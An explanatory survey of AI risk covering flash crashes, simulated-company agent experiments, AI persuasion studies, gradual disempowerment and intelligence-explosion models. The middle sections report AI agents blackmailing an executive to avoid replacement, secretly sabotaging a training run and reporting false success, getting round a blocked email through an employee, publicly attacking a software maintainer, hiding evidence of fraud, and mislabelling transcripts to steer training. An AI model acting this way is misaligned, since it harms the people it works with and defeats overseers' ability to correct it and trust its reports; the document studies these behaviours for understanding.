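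To test this explanation, Braun and colleagues examined the price steps within 5,529 crashes and upward spikes from 2007 and 2008. If many algorithms react to one another, the price should move in many small steps, but a single large order should produce one big jump. One order moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, one order was enough to pass the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed such an order, so most of these events did not need a feedback loop between machines.

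Their data recorded times only to the nearest second. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, from the same university department, repeated the analysis with much more precise data from 2014 and 2021 and again found that large single jumps were common. The gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened just before an event, which suggests that few orders were available and an ordinary trade could move the price a long way. The pattern was similar in all the years studied, although by 2021 algorithms had replaced nearly all human traders.

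Braun and Henrichs have the stronger case about most mini-crashes, because Johnson and colleagues could not see who was trading and inferred the crowding from a model. Some could still be cascades, though, since no single order dominated in roughly 40% of events. Henrichs and colleagues also suggest that orders become scarce because traders cancel them. Many traders cancelling at once would be a form of correlated behaviour, whether they were people or machines. But mini-crashes are weak evidence of how a whole market might fail. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports about a dozen a day in the United States, each directly affecting only one stock.

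### Agents in simulated companies

Nobody at Knight or CrowdStrike intended harm, but an AI agent might deliberately use its position to cause it, and researchers have tested whether current models would do so. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read all the email and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, a model with a harmless business goal learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair.

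Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Qwen3-235B did so in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt slightly. The models had no formal authority over the executive, but their access to email gave them a way to coerce someone with authority. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

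The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way for the model to protect its goal. For example, other senior staff were unreachable, and colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. The models did not misbehave when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since greatly reduced misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. However, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

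Lynch and colleagues ran new simulations in the summer of 2026 with more recent models. In one, an agent worked as a research assistant at an AI company that was about to train a model in a way the agent had objected to. The project lead had considered the objection and made a final decision to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it. Gemini put a file of zeros there, which cancelled the intended change, and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted this only when the project lead asked specific questions about the files used. The run was producing a model for release, so one altered file could have affected every user of that model.

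Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one run, and the other ten models hid none in 200 runs. Most of them sometimes interfered openly, for example by placing a hold on the run and telling the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with ordinary permissions can find a place where a small change has a large effect, without anyone telling it to look for one.

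### Influence through people

An agent that lacks access can try to work through someone who has it. In another of the summer 2026 simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that seemed to be publishing a misleading safety result. Atlas raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior employee who was worried but hesitant. It gave her documents and told her which outside channels she could use. It also helped her word a post to look like a routine question, and she posted it.

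Atlas had a legitimate concern, warned Jenny about the risks and told her that she did not have to act. The case is still worrying for anyone who relies on technical restrictions, because Atlas got around a block on its own messages by giving Jenny what she needed to send one. But another AI model played Jenny, so the simulation does not show how easily an agent could influence a real employee.

Controlled studies have tested AI persuasion on real people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did about as well as people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational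 artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while personalisation had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These studies measured changes in opinion after a conversation that participants had agreed to. Persuading an employee to share a password or approve a payment is a different task, since the employee may face punishment and can ask a colleague for advice. But an agent could approach thousands of employees and would need only one to agree.

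A real AI agent tried to pressure a person in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Willison (2026) describes how an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent submitted a minor performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that gives models broad permissions to act on a user's behalf. Shambaugh rejected the submission because matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

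The proposed change was small and apparently harmless, and the attack did not get it accepted. But widely used software runs on a vast number of computers, so pressuring one volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code could cause widespread harm. It is unclear how far the agent decided on the attack by itself. In a later post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh says the agent's anonymous operator called it a social experiment and kept it running for six days after the attack. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

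### Checks, rivals and delegation

Organisations have long guarded against employees who make mistakes or abuse their positions by splitting authority, requiring a second signature for important decisions and keeping records that auditors can inspect. Competitors can also take over a failed firm's work, and regulators can intervene. An AI that gained control of one company would still face all the others, and its first harmful acts would warn them.

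The cases support much of this argument. A five-second trading pause halted the fall in E-Mini prices. Shambaugh rejected the agent's code despite the attack. When Knight flooded the market with orders, other traders took the opposite side, some at better prices than they would otherwise have got. More than 99% of Windows computers kept working during the CrowdStrike outage. Access to one organisation will usually lead to harm that others can contain, unless the organisation supplies a great many others or the harm is irreversible.

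The reply is that these checks depend on people having the time, knowledge and independence to use them, and that organisations lose some of each when they delegate work to AI. CrowdStrike's engineers trusted an automatic check that had a bug. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), wrote that a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents was already straining maintainers' ability to review code. Maintainers might keep up if they used AI to review the contributions, but they would see less of the code themselves.

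Employees can also refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but an agent that replaces them may not. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked an agent to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 created or altered company records to conceal evidence in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models also behaved inconsistently. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to send a misleading notice in one run, and in another it warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

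Companies increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, which brings back the problem of correlated failure. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always non-compliance. When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls. When the prompt said the opposite label would be used that way, the figure fell to 17%. The model evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training.

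Under the original warning, GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. The researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the other models might do worse on different material. Even so, a checker from a different developer would have caught far more errors here. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% do. A company that replaces two human reviewers with two copies of one model may therefore have little more protection than a single check.

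## Could harm become global as institutions hand decisions to AI?

The failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike took minutes, but harm through institutional leverage can also build slowly. A company lets an AI system set its prices because the results are better, and its competitors do the same to keep up. A tax office lets an AI system choose whom to audit. No AI seizes control, and each decision may be sensible, but several researchers argue that the combined effect could be a global catastrophe because people could lose the ability to steer the institutions they depend on. Chin classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event.

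### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out an early version of the argument. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. As AI improves, institutions will get much better at pursuing measurable goals, even where these differ from what people want. Police could lower reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime, by discouraging complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people will notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems will become too complicated for people to correct, so people will delegate the correction to AI as well, which will also pursue measurable goals. Human intentions will then have little influence on where society goes.

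The argument depends heavily on the claim that correction will eventually fail. Institutions already game their measures, and people often catch them. Many countries survey the public about crime partly because police records miss so much of it. AI could make such checks cheaper, which could let researchers interview far more victims. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI helps institutions game measures more than it helps outsiders improve them. Gaming seems most likely to outpace these improvements where an institution measures its own performance.

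Christiano also describes a faster ending. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because people give useful systems more work and authority. Training might therefore not remove it. Such systems could behave well until people depended on them too much to recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

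Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, and the faster ending is only as likely as those systems are. He also warns that if people promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them of the larger danger.

### Competition between automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. His main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it replaces many of the managers, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Together they can mine, build and manufacture almost anything without outside help.

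The companies' products are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, everyone depends on the factories and nobody can stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to survive but machines do not.

Critch retells the story with changes. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going and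 that person catches up. Making one company's AI safer would not be enough to stop the process, since a less careful competitor could take that company's place.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in global risk generally. Competition favours behaviour that helps individual companies and states succeed, which may not be good for the world as a whole. The paper gives the example of fossil fuels, which companies extract because it is profitable.

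The production web requires companies that look after human interests to lose to those that do not, and fairly quickly. Whether that happens depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose careless companies reinvest 99% of their income, careful ones reinvest 95% and spend the difference on people's needs, and both earn the same return. When the careless companies have grown 10,000-fold, the careful ones will have grown about 6,900-fold. They would still be a large part of the economy, and people would have had a long time to respond.

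Human supervision could cost much more than that if it slows a company down. If companies that skip supervision grow by 20% a year and those that keep it grow by 10%, the supervised companies' size relative to their rivals halves about every eight years. Critch's story is therefore more convincing where speed decides who wins, as in trading or war, than where people only need a share of the output. A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring every company to supervise its AI, but companies abroad might not have to follow the rule.

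### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why institutions serve people in the first place. Their answer is that institutions do so partly because they need people. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
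2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
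6. If all three systems drift away from human interests, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers. States need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

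Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can make more profitable use of the same resources. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

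The weakest step in the argument is from "the state no longer needs its citizens" to "the state stops serving them". Kulveit and colleagues support it with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and often give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. Norway is only a partial counterexample because its government still needs Norwegians to work as police officers, soldiers and civil servants. AI could remove that dependence too, and no state has ever been in that position.

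### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) names two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse. The hypotheses differ in whether the trouble starts with one AI or many, whether it spreads almost everywhere at once or through particular sectors, and whether it accelerates directly or builds up as problems interact.

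Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Misinformation has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

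Arnscheidt and colleagues would call the cyberattack the hazard and the weakened society the vulnerability. Much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from the two together, and human activity can create both. A planner who looks only for the hazard would miss the years in which society became more vulnerable.

The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is its explanation of why the collapse would be permanent. Many societies have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but the world economy also recovered from it.

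Connections can prevent failures as well as spread them. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare them to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Kasirzadeh would need a further argument to show that recovery from such a collapse would be impossible. That argument could draw on what Arnscheidt and colleagues call latent risk, which exists now but matters only in some future situation. For example, if engineers had forgotten how to run a power grid without AI, the loss of skill would do little harm until the AI failed.

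The catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe could be a stable and prosperous world in which people have no influence, so their argument does not depend on a collapse. But they still have to show that the loss of influence would last. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

### Could people take the decisions back?

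People would keep a great deal of formal power. Directors can switch off an AI system, shareholders can replace directors, and voters can elect a government that restricts AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that governments could also tax the assets of AI-run companies and redistribute them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments have less power over the government than people who fund it. A country that gives up growth to keep people in charge may also lose influence to one that does not. As for owners, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the landowners, people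 with shares in AI companies would own the growing part of the economy. But many people own no shares and would have to rely on the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that in real societies people organise against changes they dislike, and that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict before it arrives. This criticism is fair to Kasirzadeh, in whose account resistance to surveillance mainly leads to more surveillance, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest at some length and argue that automated policing could make it ineffective. In one version of Critch's story, people demand a shutdown, but governments would have to fight a civil war to achieve it. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would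 lose power smoothly, but resistance can also fail or come too late.

Another objection is that delegation might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the 2025 paper, points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts on people's real wishes, might make better decisions and give people more effective control over events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this possibility, arguing that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Aligned AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence, so that people could fix problems as they appeared.

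How much an AI adviser helps depends largely on whom it works for. A company's AI could warn the directors that their industry was automating dangerously fast, but they might continue because their competitors would. AI advisers might help the companies negotiate an agreement to slow down, which would address part of Critch's worry, but they would not help people whose interests no adviser represented.

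Advice can also turn into control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning it, and that its answers affect how soon this happens. Suppose an official receives 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 are bad, and checks half of them at random. If checking always catches a bad one, about ten get through. After a few good years, the official checks only one in 20, and about 19 get through, although the AI is no worse than before. A pre-launch test that measured how much harm a single answer could do would miss this change.

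The thesis is also hard to disprove. Kulveit and colleagues say that strong growth could hide a loss of influence, and Christiano expects there may be no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. If prosperity and public satisfaction do not count as evidence against the thesis, it is unclear what evidence would.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by proposing things to measure, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. A rise in these numbers would show that people were delegating more, but not that they had lost control. Recording what happens when organisations try to reverse a delegation would be more informative. The thesis would look much weaker if they could still do so cheaply as AI took on more work, and stronger if reversals became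 rarer because nobody could afford them or knew how to do the work.

### What institutions have delegated so far

The available figures mostly measure how many organisations use AI, which is easier to count than the decisions they hand to it. In *The state of AI in 2025*, the consulting firm McKinsey (2025) reported that 88% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. Only 23% were expanding their use of AI agents anywhere in the organisation, and no more than 10% in any one function. Small firms used AI much less. A US Census Bureau survey that includes them found that only about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025.

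Government use of AI was growing quickly from a low level. The US Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. A reported "use" can be anything from a tool that summarises documents to one that helps decide who receives a benefit, so the totals are weak evidence of how much authority officials have given up.

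The US military's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, is a more direct test because its users make life-and-death decisions very quickly. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

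Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but about 21 people working around the clock could spend half an hour on each. To judge whether the pace allowed careful review, outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they had and how often they rejected one. Outdated intelligence could also mislead a person who worked slowly and without AI. The pace could plausibly have left fewer chances to notice the mistake, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

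### Where autonomous harm begins

If a person approved the Minab strike, it formally counts as harm by people using AI. An agent that chose and attacked a target without approval would clearly cause harm autonomously. Many cases will fall in between, because a person can approve a decision without really making it. A reasonable test is whether that person had the time, information and authority to refuse, and whether a refusal would have changed the outcome.

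Critch gives an example in which a human decision makes no difference. Two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each has publicly told its officers to retaliate with full force if the system reports one. One system malfunctions, and the officers start the same war that a fully automatic system would have started.

Slow delegation blurs the line further because authority can move to AI without anyone deciding to move it, as it did when the official checked fewer recommendations after a few good years. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises a distinction by Bales (2024) between AI dominating people by exercising power over them, incapacitating them by undermining their ability to get what they want, and disenfranchising them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The people affected by the official's decisions could end up disenfranchised even though no AI had tried to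 dominate anyone and the official still signed every letter. An incident database that recorded only whether a person had approved each action would count all of the resulting harm as human use of AI.

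## Can an AI's capability gain feed on itself?

AI companies are also handing AI research over to AI. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, capability gain could feed on itself, and each improvement might arrive sooner than the one before. Whether that happens depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on what research needs besides intelligence.

### The idea of an intelligence explosion

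In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* notes that Good was mainly describing how such an explosion would begin.

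*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can slow down even after machines become better researchers than people. This would happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if research ran short of something else it needs.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a question of returns on investment, namely how much extra thinking an AI gains by spending some of its thinking on improving its own hardware or algorithms. He doubted that the returns would fall steeply, because human ancestors evolved much greater abilities without needing ever larger amounts of natural selection. The analogy is weak, because how hard it was for evolution to improve brains is little evidence of how hard it will be for researchers to improve software.

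The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but after what Bostrom called the "crossover", the system does, so the effort rises with the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at this stage but had no way to measure it.

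### When progress speeds up

Researchers now mostly use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, A, which is how much a company can get out of a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. The model says that

dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1−β)

where E is research effort and δ is a constant. The return to research effort, λ, is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52% faster. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and constant effort, the growth rate of A falls by 29% each time A doubles.

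When people do the research, E rises only if companies hire more of them. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Each doubling therefore takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 7.5 years, but real software would approach some physical limit first, and the equation would stop applying.

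If β is instead 0.857, λ/β is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 20% longer than the last, and ten doublings take almost 13 years. Software with λ/β below 1 therefore keeps improving, though more and more slowly, unlike an epidemic with a reproduction number below 1, which dies out.

Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. Suppose that automating research initially makes progress ten times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. Even with λ/β at 0.7, which is too low for the feedback to sustain itself, ten doublings would take only about 15 months. Regulators who had expected those gains to take five years would have little time to respond.

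In this model, the growth rate is also proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, an AI with 1% of its developer's compute would at first improve itself about 16 times more slowly than the developer's own AI researchers.

### Estimates from past research

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from historical data without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, the ratio would be 2.

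Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their estimate alongside those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024).

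| Study | Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. Vision and chess programs may also be poor guides to language models. A more basic problem is that companies bought far more compute during the years these studies cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the added compute.

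Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large an explosion would be. Their paper adds two quantities to the model: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software is from its limits. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a summary of the paper, they put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more compute, so software alone would have to match their combined effect.

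The second probability depends heavily on the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimated these limits by interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. Davidson later conceded, in a reply to comments, that the paper had greatly understated the uncertainty about these limits and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range further down as well would raise the chance of a small explosion that soon stops.

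### Experiments need compute

AI researchers, like human ones, need chips to test their ideas. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no more chips than before might only have a longer queue of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start equal in amount and importance, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort. With σ below 1, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas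 get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. They did, and Whitfill and Wu's first model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

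But what works in a small model may not work in a large one, and the largest models kept growing. The second model therefore measures compute by the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its latest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking produces no extra progress without more frontier experiments.

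Neither figure is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. They acknowledge that this in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs the second model compares. The estimates are more useful for showing that the dispute is about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the models they are trying to improve.

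Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers could choose experiments more carefully and extract more information from each one. Eth and Davidson add that past efficiency gains reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster as software improved. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to match the latest model, because companies can use the same gains to train more capable models. That raises the standard an experiment has to meet.

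Cunningham and colleagues also note that many past algorithmic improvements worked much better in large training runs than in small ones. AI researchers might therefore discover excellent algorithms that their company could not benefit from until it had more chips. But human researchers may have found such algorithms because companies were scaling up and wanted them. If compute were fixed, AI researchers could look instead for algorithms that don't need more chips.

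Compute would not stay fixed for long, because more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production. The last two could remove a shortage of compute, but they take longer because people or robots have to build factories and power supplies.

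### Two estimates from 2026

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, replaced the single quantity A with two, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it already performs. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough because people become the bottleneck. In the strictest version of the model, where doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another, if people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, concentrating on them can raise output at most tenfold, however many AI researchers are added. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

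Tadepalli divided the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and got 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability was 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

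Small changes to the assumptions can push the efficiency figure below 1. Tadepalli measured research effort by staff numbers, but companies' experimental compute was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.10. Dividing 0.92 by that gives 0.84. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to assess the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. In the other direction, the model doesn't fully account for AI with better judgement than any human about what to research, which it treats only as a gain in efficiency.

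Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the current feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with ECI, the general index that Anthropic's researchers used to forecast when small models might replicate. A threefold gain in software efficiency adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. By the Cunningham team's figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

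Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold.

However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gains may have come late. If productivity rose by 20% over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level after the next eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

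The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or making code run faster, but only slowly at tasks where nobody can easily tell good work from bad. Even within AI research, speeding up one part of the process would eventually leave the other parts limiting progress. If two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary speedup a "growth spurt".

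### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimated the length of task at which a model fails half the time. One task, speeding up a financial testing tool, takes a programmer about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On this measure, GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could handle tasks of around three hours.

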